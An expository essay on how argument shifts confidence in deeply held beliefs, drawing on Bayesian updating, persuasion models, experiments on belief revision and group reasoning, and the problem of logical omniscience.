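# Can argument change deeply held beliefs, and how far?

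## What it means for an argument to change a belief

To argue with someone is to give them reasons to think a claim is true or false. Philosophers have mostly regarded this as the proper way to settle a disagreement. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how well it works, and they disagree about both the evidence and what should count as success.

Suppose Martin is 95% sure that the death penalty deters murder. A friend objects that a neighbouring state abolished the death penalty and its murder rate did not rise. Martin decides this is a fair point and becomes 90% sure. If a pollster asked him the next day whether the death penalty deters murder, he would still say yes. But he now thinks there is a 10% chance that he is wrong, twice what he thought before, which is a large change for a single remark. It seems right to call this persuasion, although a yes-or-no question can't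 detect it.

### Confidence and changing sides

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence, measured from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson (2020) gives two of her own as examples, about 0.9999 that 1 + 1 = 2 and about 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny. Martin's prior is his credence before he heard the objection, 0.95, and his posterior is his credence afterward, 0.90. The objection is counter-evidence, meaning evidence or argument against what a person already believes. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, governs how far it should lower his credence.

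Few people think in such exact numbers. The philosopher Richard Holton, whom Jackson quotes, thinks credences are foreign to us and that our natural state is plain, all-out belief. Still, people are surer of some things than of others, which, as Jackson notes, is hard to describe without degrees of some sort. It is sensible to read "95%" as a rough report of an imprecise feeling. A five-point change in one person's report might be noise, but an average change of that size across thousands of people, measured against a comparison group, probably isn't.

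Someone can lose confidence in a view without changing sides. On one account, to believe something is just to have a credence in it above some threshold. Whether Martin still believes in deterrence then depends on the threshold, since he has stopped believing if it is 0.92 but not if it is 0.8. Jackson reports that defenders of a fixed threshold struggle to pick one that doesn't look arbitrary, and that others let it vary with the context or the stakes. High confidence also doesn't always seem to amount to belief. Someone holding one ticket in a fair hundred-ticket lottery should be 99% sure that it will lose, yet many philosophers deny that she should simply believe it will lose.

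Whether someone changes sides is therefore a poor measure of what an argument did. A person whose confidence drifts from 52% to 48% has changed sides with hardly any thought, while Martin thought hard and stayed on the same side. Changing sides still matters for what people do afterwards, such as how they vote.

Whether Martin has "changed his mind" depends on what the phrase means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing for the website Edge, treats belief as a matter of degree and concludes that he changes his mind every time he learns something. Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, follows Annette Baier and Daniel Dennett in holding that a real change of mind involves reflective self-correction. If a bump on the head alters your beliefs, you haven't changed your mind. These views conflict less than they appear to, since Bostrom is talking about the size of the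 change and Woodard about how it came about. Martin's change is small, but it came from second thoughts about the evidence. A man who went from 95% to 40% because everyone in his new office thought that way would have changed his belief much more, but might still fail Woodard's test.

### Belief, attitude and action

Martin's credence is about a matter of fact, whereas his attitude to the death penalty is an overall leaning for or against it. That attitude may rest on much besides deterrence, such as a belief that murderers deserve to die. His actions, such as signing a petition, are distinct from both.

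Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence*, describe the classic account, in which people combine their beliefs into a kind of running total that shapes their attitudes. Someone's attitude to vaccination, for example, often comes from the sum of what they believe about vaccines, including whether vaccines prevent disease. If that is right, an argument can overturn one belief while the others sustain the attitude. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) starts from this pattern in studies of fact-checking, where corrections reliably change beliefs but barely change attitudes. Its explanation is that many corrections target beliefs that the attitude never depended on.

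The link between belief and action is even looser. Lee and Albarracín (2026), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, call the association often modest and dependent on context. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 14,779 British adults talked with AI chatbots. Some of the chatbots tried to persuade people to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted about something neutral. In the second study, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 of a standard deviation. The researchers had given the chatbots eight strategies. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signing, and across the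 eight strategies the two effects were not significantly correlated.

With only eight strategies to compare, all of which raised signing by similar amounts, a modest link could have gone unnoticed, though the first study also found no link across fifteen conditions. An exploratory analysis helps explain the result. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Since supporters can be persuaded to sign without changing any belief, we could learn very little about what happened to Martin from a count of signatures.

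### Persuasion and manipulation

Martin's friend could have got him to 90% by other means, such as hinting that their circle thinks less of people who favour executions. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them.

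Manipulation includes more than deception. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a man called Irving who has failed to give Tonya convincing reasons to drop a plan, and lists what he might try next. He could nag her, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will scorn her, or get her to doubt her own judgment. Nagging doesn't require deceiving her, and neither does peer pressure if the warning about her friends is true.

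Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. They have tried defining it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, and as pressure short of coercion, but each definition has trouble with clear cases. If "bypassing reason" means something like hypnosis, then guilt trips don't count as manipulation. If it means any influence that isn't strictly rational, then a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs does count, which seems wrong. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging, and defining it as pressure leaves out what a con man does.

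Rational persuasion is easier to define as offering reasons that the hearer can examine and reject. The definition must also account for a point the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Claudia Mills, that a manipulator may knowingly present bad reasons as good ones. If Martin's friend made up the figures about the neighbouring state, the friend manipulated him, even if Martin reasoned faultlessly. Martin's credence falls by the same five points either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires checking what the friend said as well as measuring Martin's belief before and after.

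### How people should respond and how they do

The five points also don't show whether Martin responded well. According to Tomat (2024), epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, is mainly about how people should form and revise beliefs, while psychology is about how they actually do. Martin's friend offered one state and one comparison. The murder rate might have stayed flat for many other reasons, so perhaps Martin should have moved two points. Or perhaps he never had good grounds for 95% and should have moved thirty. An experimenter can record the five points, but to call them too few she needs a standard for how far Martin should have moved, and that standard is open to argument. Someone who doesn't change his mind at all may be dogmatic, or he may have noticed a flaw in the objection.

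### What makes a belief deeply held

People call a belief deeply held for at least three reasons, and these often get run together.

The simplest sense in which a belief can be deeply held is that the person is confident in it. A woman may be almost certain that she left her car on the third floor of a car park, yet she readily gives up the belief when she finds the car on the second. Even great confidence doesn't alone make a belief hard to change if the counter-evidence is good enough.

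Other beliefs are deeply held because many further beliefs depend on them. Darmstadter (2021), in *The Limits of Argument*, gives the example of OPERA, a physics experiment whose team announced in September 2011 that it had observed neutrinos, particles with very little mass, apparently travelling faster than light. Most physicists withheld judgement, because too much of physics depends on the speed of light being an upper limit to abandon it over one result. By the following July, the team had traced the anomaly to faults in its equipment. Darmstadter draws here on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that people faced with a surprise make the least disruptive change they can, giving up peripheral beliefs and keeping central ones. Quine also thought that a person could hold on to any statement by making drastic enough changes to their other beliefs.

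Some beliefs form part of who a person is. Darmstadter mentions transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ. A believer's view on this may have little effect on what she does outside church, but giving it up could mean leaving the church and losing many of her friends.

A belief can have one of these features without the others. The churchgoer might privately be rather unsure about the doctrine and hardly ever reason from it, yet still find it very hard to abandon. For most physicists, giving up the speed limit would upset a great deal of theory but wouldn't lose them any friends. An argument needs strong evidence to change a belief that is merely held with confidence. To change a central belief, it probably also needs to explain what would replace the things that rested on it. Where a belief holds a person's social life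 together, the obstacle may not be a lack of evidence. Experimenters who identify "deeply held" beliefs by asking people how sure they are will include some of these beliefs and miss others.

### Working rationality

All of this assumes that people can respond to reasons, though they plainly can't do so perfectly. An ideal reasoner would draw every consequence of her beliefs, and there are infinitely many. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, observes that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the universe runs down, would face such limits.

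Cherniak also rules out the opposite extreme, a mind that draws no conclusions from its beliefs. His example is a Sherlock Holmes story. To find a hidden photograph, Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches his opponent run to the hiding place. The trick works because the opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and infers that it needs rescuing. We constantly predict one another in this way, and we could not if people's beliefs had no bearing on what they did. Cherniak concludes that real people must make some of the sound inferences that their beliefs and aims call for, though not all of them. In a related proposal from the 1950s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes, the economist Herbert Simon suggested replacing the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one whose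 information and computing power are those of an actual organism.

Cherniak's standard is low, however, because he was asking what it takes to have beliefs at all. A person who only ever rationalizes, fixing the conclusion first and finding the reasons afterwards, could easily meet it, just as a defence lawyer can make many sound inferences in support of a conclusion fixed in advance. Working rationality, meaning ordinary people's actual capacity to respond to reasons, has to involve more than this. It is limited and makes mistakes, but at least some of the time the reasons decide the conclusion, even one the person would rather have avoided. The dispute is over whether that capacity still functions when the belief is deeply held.

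### Mill's claim and four positions

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic statement of confidence in argument's power to change beliefs. Mill wrote that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that isn't self-evident, but that they can correct their errors through discussion and experience, so that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument". For this to happen, he added, someone has to bring the facts and arguments before the mind. People need discussion as well as experience because few facts are clear without explanation.

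Dutilh Novaes thinks Mill is too optimistic. *Can arguments change minds?* separates Mill's view into a descriptive claim, that people do change their minds when they meet good arguments, and an evaluative claim, that their beliefs improve as a result. "Gradually" could mean over an evening, over a lifetime, or over generations as the holders of an old opinion die. Mill could therefore be right about societies even if Martin never changed his mind, provided that arguments persuaded his children.

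Suppose, then, that Martin hears the objection and stays at 95%. There are four main ways to understand him.

- Reasons add up. A good argument moves a reasonable person some distance, often a short one, so Martin either moved too little to notice or heard a weaker objection than his friend supposed. More good arguments should move him further. Among recent writers, Hugo Mercier and Alexander Coppock hold views of this kind.
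- People reason to protect what they believe. Martin wanted the objection to fail and went looking for a flaw until he found one, and a better objection would have set him looking harder. Dutilh Novaes cites Charles Taber, Milton Lodge and Dan Kahan for this position.
- Resistance is often rational. Given everything else Martin knows, and the sources he has reason to trust, staying where he is may be the correct response, even to an argument he can't answer on the spot.
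- Argument needs shared starting points. If Martin and his friend disagree about what would even count as evidence of deterrence, the objection gives him no reason to move. Robert Fogelin called conflicts of this sort deep disagreements, and doubted that argument could resolve them.

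## The view that good arguments shift confidence by degrees

His friend's remark about one state's flat murder rate lowered Martin's confidence from 95% to 90%. If reasons add up, we can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a second or a fifth remark of the same quality should move him. The rule also explains why the same arguments can reverse one person's view and seem to leave another's unchanged.

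### How reasons add up

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 5% amounts to odds of 1 to 19. The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

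Bayes' rule is usually written with the posterior probability of a claim equal to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The posterior probability that the claim is false has the same divisor, so it cancels when the first posterior is divided by the second. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

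Martin's credence that the death penalty does not deter murder rose from 5% to 10%, or from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 1 to 9, so he treated his friend's remark as having a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. In effect, he judged that a flat murder rate was about twice as probable if the death penalty does not deter murder as if it does. In a second case, Martin starts again at 5% and hears five independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of exactly 2. His cousin, who starts at 0.1%, hears the same five.

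| Arguments heard | Martin's credence | His cousin's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 3.1% |

Each argument in the table doubles the odds. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The log of the posterior odds equals the log of the prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. In base 2, each argument therefore adds one unit, whoever hears it and whatever they have heard already. An equally good argument on the other side would subtract one.

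On this scale, Martin and his cousin have moved the same distance. In percentage points, he has moved 58 and she has moved only 3, because she started much lower. A pollster asking for a yes or no would record that he changed his answer and she didn't. The gap between their starting points, 0.1% for her and 5% for him, is about 5.7 units, which is more than Martin covers in the whole table. She would need ten arguments of this strength to get just past even odds.

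A credence of exactly 0 or 1 never changes, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006) take this to capture the ordinary idea that an argument needs a hearer who is somewhat open to change. From any other starting point, enough suitable evidence would eventually outweigh the prior, though such evidence is often missing in real disputes.

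### Counting the same reason twice

The addition is correct only if Martin works out each likelihood ratio given what he has already heard. Suppose the friend then shows him a newspaper article reporting the same flat murder rate in the same state. If Martin already trusts the figure, he would expect such an article whether or not the death penalty deters murder, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change his confidence. If he counted it as a new argument with a ratio of 2, his confidence would rise from 10% to 18% for no reason.

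The extreme case is an argument that restates its own conclusion. Hahn and Oaksford's example is "God exists, because God exists". Philosophers have long puzzled over how such an argument can be logically valid and yet obviously terrible. On the Bayesian account, it is terrible because it changes nobody's confidence that God exists.

Most pieces of evidence that overlap do so only partly. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had a language model label each piece of evidence for its strength and for how far it duplicated other pieces. In one case, George Gowens was accused of robbing Ann Griffiths of a banknote on the highway. She testified that he tore the note from her hand and, when questioned, that she had not been drunk. A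 juror shouldn't count these as two separate reasons to convict, because both depend on her word. Her sobriety still matters, though, because it affects how far the juror should trust her account of the robbery.

People also make the opposite mistake, failing to see that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein start from this observation in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a positive result on either of two independent tests raises the probability of having it to 10%. A patient who tests positive on both has a 55% chance of being ill, because each result multiplies the odds by 11, but it is easy to assume the chance is still about 10%.

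### Why an advocate's arguments need a discount

Suppose Martin, now 90% confident that the death penalty deters murder, is about to look up whether murders rose in another state that abolished it. He thinks the chance of a rise is 60% if the death penalty deters and 30% if it doesn't, which makes the overall chance 57%. Finding a rise would increase his confidence to 94.7%, while finding none, which has a 43% chance, would lower it to 83.7%. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 90%.

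A rational person's confidence before seeing new evidence always equals the confidence she expects, on average, to have afterward. She can think, as Martin does, that the evidence is more likely to move her one way than the other, but then the less likely result must move her further. If Martin knew for certain that tonight's reading would lower his confidence to 80%, he would already have whatever reason there is to be 80% confident, and he should lower it now.

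Martin therefore has to be careful with a friend who only ever brings arguments against the death penalty. He can predict that the next argument will be against it, so merely receiving one shouldn't change his confidence. On the figures above, a state chosen at random whose murder rate did not rise has a likelihood ratio of 1.75 against deterrence. But suppose the friend searched ten states for one. If the ten are independent, he had a 99.4% chance of finding at least one even if the death penalty deters, and practically 100% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of "my friend found a state" is then about 1.006, so the example should barely change Martin's confidence, even though it is true. If the friend had reported all ten results, Martin wouldn't need to discount them. And if a friend with ten states to choose from can only offer a weak example, Martin should become more confident in deterrence.

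Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply the same reasoning to trust in general. On their Bayesian account, source reliability and argument content combine by multiplication, so an excellent argument that rests wholly on an unreliable person's word gets little or no weight.

A hearer who makes all these corrections can still be steered. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the case of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to get the verdict right and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% probable. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if she has no evidence, and convicts 30% if an investigation reveals the whole truth.

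The prosecutor can do better by choosing what to investigate. The law obliges him to report the result in full, but he decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. Of a hundred defendants, his best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. The judge knows this, so when she sees an incriminating result, she correctly concludes that the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough to convict. She convicts 60 of the hundred, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

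Her average credence is still 30%, since it rises to 50% in 60% of cases and falls to zero in the other 40%. The prosecutor has greatly changed her verdicts without changing her average belief. She gains nothing from his work, because she is right 70 times in a hundred, just as she would have been by acquitting everyone. His success depends heavily on her convicting at even odds. If she demanded 90% certainty, he could get at most 33 convictions in a hundred, compared with 30 from full disclosure.

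This prosecutor reveals every result he gets. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) removes that restriction. The persuader runs as many experiments as she likes in private and reveals only the results she chooses, along with the design of the experiments behind them. The hearer knows that she may be holding back others. Under a simple condition, she can still do as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. The discount that made the friend's ten-state search unconvincing therefore doesn't protect a rational hearer from every kind of selection, at least when the persuader can choose a better-designed search.

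A persuader needs to know how confident the audience already is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes a hypothetical prosecutor new to a court who knows only that it convicts 40% of defendants. From the averaging principle, she can infer surprisingly little about how many are guilty. If each convicted defendant was barely 50% likely to be guilty and the acquitted were certainly innocent, about 20% of all defendants would be guilty. If the convicted were certainly guilty and each acquitted defendant was just under 50% likely to be, the figure would be nearly 70%.

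### What makes an everyday argument strong

Few arguments state probabilities, but Hahn and Oaksford have spent much of their work trying to show that Bayes' rule still explains why some everyday arguments are better than others, most fully in *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007). They want a standard for how far an argument should shift someone's confidence. In *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* (2020), Hahn complains that psychologists who study persuasion often select their "strong" arguments by asking a sample of people which ones seem strong. This method shows which arguments people find convincing, but not whether they are right to find them convincing.

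On the Bayesian account, an argument's strength can mean either how convinced the hearer ends up or how much the argument changed her mind, and the two are easily confused. The first is her posterior, which depends heavily on her prior. The likelihood ratio is a natural measure of the second. Martin's cousin ends up at 3.1% and still thinks her opponents are almost certainly wrong, but she could agree with Martin that each of the five arguments had a likelihood ratio of 2. Hahn and Oaksford point out that people with different priors should agree about which reasons are stronger, unless they also disagree about the reasons themselves.

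That last exception covers many real arguments. They borrow the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe's example of an argument that killing a living human being is always bad, that abortion kills a living human being, and that abortion is therefore bad. For someone who already believes that a fetus is a living human being, this may be an adequate proof. For someone who doesn't, it is hardly an argument at all, even though the words and the logic are the same. So it may be impossible to say how good an argument is without specifying its audience.

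The account does best with the traditional fallacies, the patterns of bad argument that textbooks warn against. One of these is the argument from ignorance. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is silly. "This drug is safe, because no trial has found side effects" has much the same form, yet we rely on it when we take medicines. The likelihood ratio explains the difference. Nobody would have a proof that ghosts don't exist even if there were none, so the lack of a proof is about equally probable whether or not they exist. Similarly, if no one has run any trials of the drug, the absence of reported side effects is no evidence of safety. But suppose each trial has an even chance of finding side effects in a harmful drug and never finds them in a safe one. Then one clean trial has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety, and ten independent clean trials have a combined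 ratio of 1,024.

Appeals to authority work similarly. An expert's opinion is good evidence if she would probably have said something else had the claim been false, while the opinion of a powerful person who would have said the same regardless is poor evidence. Hahn calls this property diagnosticity. It is useful because people must ask how they could have come to hear the argument if its conclusion were wrong. She concedes that researchers have analyzed only a handful of the fallacies in detail this way.

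One objection to this approach is that people can't put numbers on most premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that the numbers can be as rough as the problem allows, and that five grades from "very unlikely" to "almost certain" are often enough. Another objection is that it is unclear what to believe before there is any evidence. If an urn holds white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, and half the coloured balls are red and half blue, a person who knows nothing else might give white a probability of one half (white or coloured) or one third (white, red or blue). Hahn and Oaksford answer that no one can be consistently ignorant about everything, and that the starting point stops mattering after enough draws from the urn. In Martin's dispute, though, the starting point may always matter, because few states have abolished the death penalty and nobody can produce more cases at will.

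The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton also objects that probability theory can't guarantee an old principle named after Theophrastus, which holds that a chain of deductive steps supports its conclusion at least as well as its weakest link. The Bayesian answer seems to me more sensible, or at least safer.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of five independent premises should be only 59% sure that all five are true. This is a good reason to distrust a long argument even when each step looks fine.

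### How ordinary reasoners compare with the rule

Psychologists began comparing people with Bayes' rule in the 1960s. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a chapter first published in 1968, summed up the early results. People changed their opinions in an orderly way and usually in proportion to what the rule required, but by too little. It took roughly two to five observations to move them as far as one should have. If that held for Martin, the five arguments in the table would bring him to between 9.5% and 23%, instead of the 62.7% the rule requires.

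Edwards thought that people understood what each observation meant by itself, and that their main difficulty was combining the observations. If he was right, someone can understand the force of every argument in a debate and still adjust her confidence much too little, even if she has no wish to protect her view.

For decades most researchers thought that people's usual error was to react too little to evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler noticed that the comparable experiments had used only fairly strong evidence. They showed 500 people two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and drew a card from one that a computer had picked at random. The participants then gave the probability that the card came from each deck. By changing the mix of suits, the researchers could make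 a single card almost worthless or nearly conclusive as evidence.

Almost everyone moved in the right direction, and on average people treated stronger evidence as stronger. But measured on a logarithmic scale, they treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overrating evidence to underrating it at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. On the curve that the researchers fitted to the answers, people would read a ratio of 2 almost correctly but treat a ratio of 20 as only 7.6. With a ratio of 20, someone starting at 5% would therefore reach 29% instead of 51%.

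Augenblick and colleagues suggest this happens because people can tell which conclusion evidence supports but have only a vague idea of how strong it is, so they overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket has little effect on the odds, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

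They found the same pattern in betting and financial markets, where no one knows the correct probability. Their test used a consequence of the averaging principle, that a rational person's beliefs should, on average, move around only as much as her uncertainty shrinks. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, moved too much when the outcome was months away, and by the right amount or too little within two weeks of it.

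An earlier version of the paper also found that people reacted too little to the number of signals they received, which is closer to Edwards's finding. When they could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. So a single weak argument may well sway people more than it should, and many decent ones may sway them less than they should.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Martin. People have no emotional stake in a deck of cards, and the theory assumes that they know which way the evidence points. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to under-react in general when the direction is unclear, and each side in a political argument may dispute it. A later model, in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, also suggests that the pattern can fail to hold when people neglect several features of the evidence at once.

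### When the correct argument wins

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more optimistic about ordinary reasoning, provided that people do it together. They hold that reasoning is mainly for exchanging arguments. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they describe people as biased and lazy when producing reasons, but much more objective and demanding when judging other people's. If so, experiments on people reasoning alone would show reasoning at its worst.

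Their favourite evidence comes from puzzles such as the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and must say which ones to turn over to check an if–then rule. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 10% to 20% of people working alone solved it, compared with 70% to 80% of those who discussed it in small groups. The groups might have done this well because their members recognized a good argument, or because they deferred to whoever sounded surest.

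In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate these explanations. They gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each student then read another participant's argument, which was printed to remove tone of voice and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious". Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched 45% of the time. No student with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

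A further experiment used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at Patrick, who isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most readers first want to know whether Linda is married. If she is, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. The people who were most confident in their original answers were as likely to change them as the least confident. In group discussions, among both adults and ten-year-olds, the member with the right answer nearly always persuaded the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many of those persuaded could then solve new problems of the same kind, so they had evidently understood the argument.

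Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that discussion could also spread a counterintuitive correct answer through large groups. The answer spread much less or not at all when people could only show one another their answers. Across six studies in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that people, even specialists, underestimated how much discussion would help with the Wason task.

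Confidence does matter in some groups. Trouche and colleagues cite a study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident person was wrong, and seven of those pairs settled on the wrong answer. The puzzle experiments show that people can follow a good argument against a confident opinion, but not that they usually do.

They also show something different from Martin's five points. A student who sees that the ball costs 5 cents goes from fairly sure of one answer to almost certain of another in a few seconds. She can check the sum herself, so she doesn't need to allow for an unreliable source, and after checking she has hardly anything left to weigh. She hasn't learned any new fact about bats or balls, so Bayes' rule in its simple form doesn't account for her change of mind.

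### Questions without a provable answer

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed group problems on a scale. At one end are problems whose answers people can demonstrate, as in mathematics and logic, and at the other are matters of judgement or taste. If an answer is demonstrable, one member who has it may be enough to persuade the group, which researchers call "truth wins". On matters of judgement, groups tend to go with a large majority.

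In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi (2025) tested how political subject matter affects people's answers to logical problems. Argentine students judged whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises, first alone and then in groups of four or five. With everyday factual content, accuracy rose from 71% alone to 78% in groups, and "truth wins" described the groups' answers slightly better than the alternatives did. Even with this content it was a weak rule, since groups in which only one person had started with the right answer reached it just 27% of the time.

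When the arguments concerned abortion, groups still did better than individuals, at 77% against 67%, but the majority rule now fitted their answers best. The researchers had kept the same logical forms, so the change of subject made no difference to whether an argument was valid. This is only one study, and 92% of the students favoured abortion rights, so few groups can have disagreed much about the issue itself. Still, if a controversial subject can make a provable answer less persuasive, one would expect argument to be less effective when no answer can be proved.

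Martin's belief about deterrence is somewhere in between. The question has a true answer, but his friend can't demonstrate it over dinner as he could the price of a ball, so Martin has to weigh partial evidence and decide whom to trust. People do shift their views on questions like this. In the 20 survey experiments in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016), attitudes shifted towards the information presented by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

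Martin's belief that murderers deserve to die is harder to fit into the scheme, because it isn't clear what he could observe that would be twice as probable if they deserve it as if they don't. Hahn and Oaksford deal with arguments about what to do by also considering how much people care about the outcome. They compare the argument that legalizing cannabis will increase heroin use with the argument that it will increase listening to reggae. Even if the two outcomes were equally likely, the heroin argument would be much stronger, because most people mind heroin use more. Someone who saw nothing wrong with heroin use would find both arguments weak, and better evidence that it would increase would not strengthen either one for her.

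## How an argument can persuade someone who learns no new facts

A student who works out that the ball costs 5 cents uses only what the puzzle told her. Martin could be in a similar position if he had known for years that the neighbouring state abolished the death penalty, and had seen its murder figures, but never connected them until his friend did. He would have learned no new fact about that state, yet it seems right for him to become less sure of deterrence. Moral arguments often work this way too, by showing people what their own principles imply.

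Bayes' rule in its usual form can't explain any of these cases, because it assumes a reasoner who has already thought of everything.

### The reasoner who has thought of everything

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons you might be unsure what a computer will print. You may not know what input it received, in which case thinking won't help and you have to look. Or you may know the input and the program but not have worked out the answer, as with a program that reports whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. In the second case, you can and should change your beliefs just by thinking for longer.

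Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about what follows logically from one's beliefs. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In standard logic, a mathematical truth follows from any claim, including the claim that 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of that digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Someone who met it would already believe every consequence of her beliefs, so she could never learn anything from a purely deductive argument.

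The usual defence of the laws of probability is that a person whose credences break them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing that the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the customer doesn't. If the digit is a 7 and a customer gives that a 10% chance, she will sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7, and so is certain to lose 90 cents.

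It seems harsh to call her irrational. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, the philosopher Garber calls it absurd to treat ignorance of logic so differently from ignorance of the world. He thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### Letting people be unsure about logic

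In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic version of personal probability. Roughly, a person has to be certain of a logical truth only once she knows it is one. Accepting a bet she is bound to lose shows she is irrational only if she could tell from what she knows that she would lose. On this view, a student who first answers "10 cents" is mistaken but not necessarily irrational. When she checks the sum, she gains knowledge that her credences must then respect.

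This allows an argument to teach people something, but gives them little guidance until they have followed the argument to the end. Garrabrant and colleagues complain that such proposals leave open how confident to be in a claim when you suspect, but haven't proved, that it follows from your other beliefs. Garber adds that if the rules depend on how much logic each person knows, little of the useful mathematics remains.

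The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone. Garber discusses a model of this kind in which people work towards consistency. When someone discovers that one claim implies another, she adjusts her credences to make them as consistent as she can.

The model requires a person's degrees of confidence to fit together, but they can do so in too many ways. Suppose a physicist is 40% sure of a theory, and 30% sure that the theory and a certain prediction are both true. She then proves that the theory implies the prediction. The two figures now have to be equal, because the theory can't be true unless the prediction is too. She could lower the first to 30%, raise the second to 40%, or move both to 60%. The model allows all three, so it doesn't settle whether her proof should make her more confident in the theory, less confident, or neither.

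### Old evidence and new connections

Garber was trying to answer a challenge that Glymour raised in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980). Since the middle of the nineteenth century, astronomers had known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way that existing theory didn't explain. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it accounted for the shift, and other physicists found this extremely persuasive. According to Bayes' rule, the shift should not have made them more confident in the theory, because they already knew about it. If you are already certain of some evidence, its probability is 1 whether or not the theory is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Even if you start out 99% sure of the evidence, becoming certain of it raises the probability of a theory that implies it from 10% to only 10.1%.

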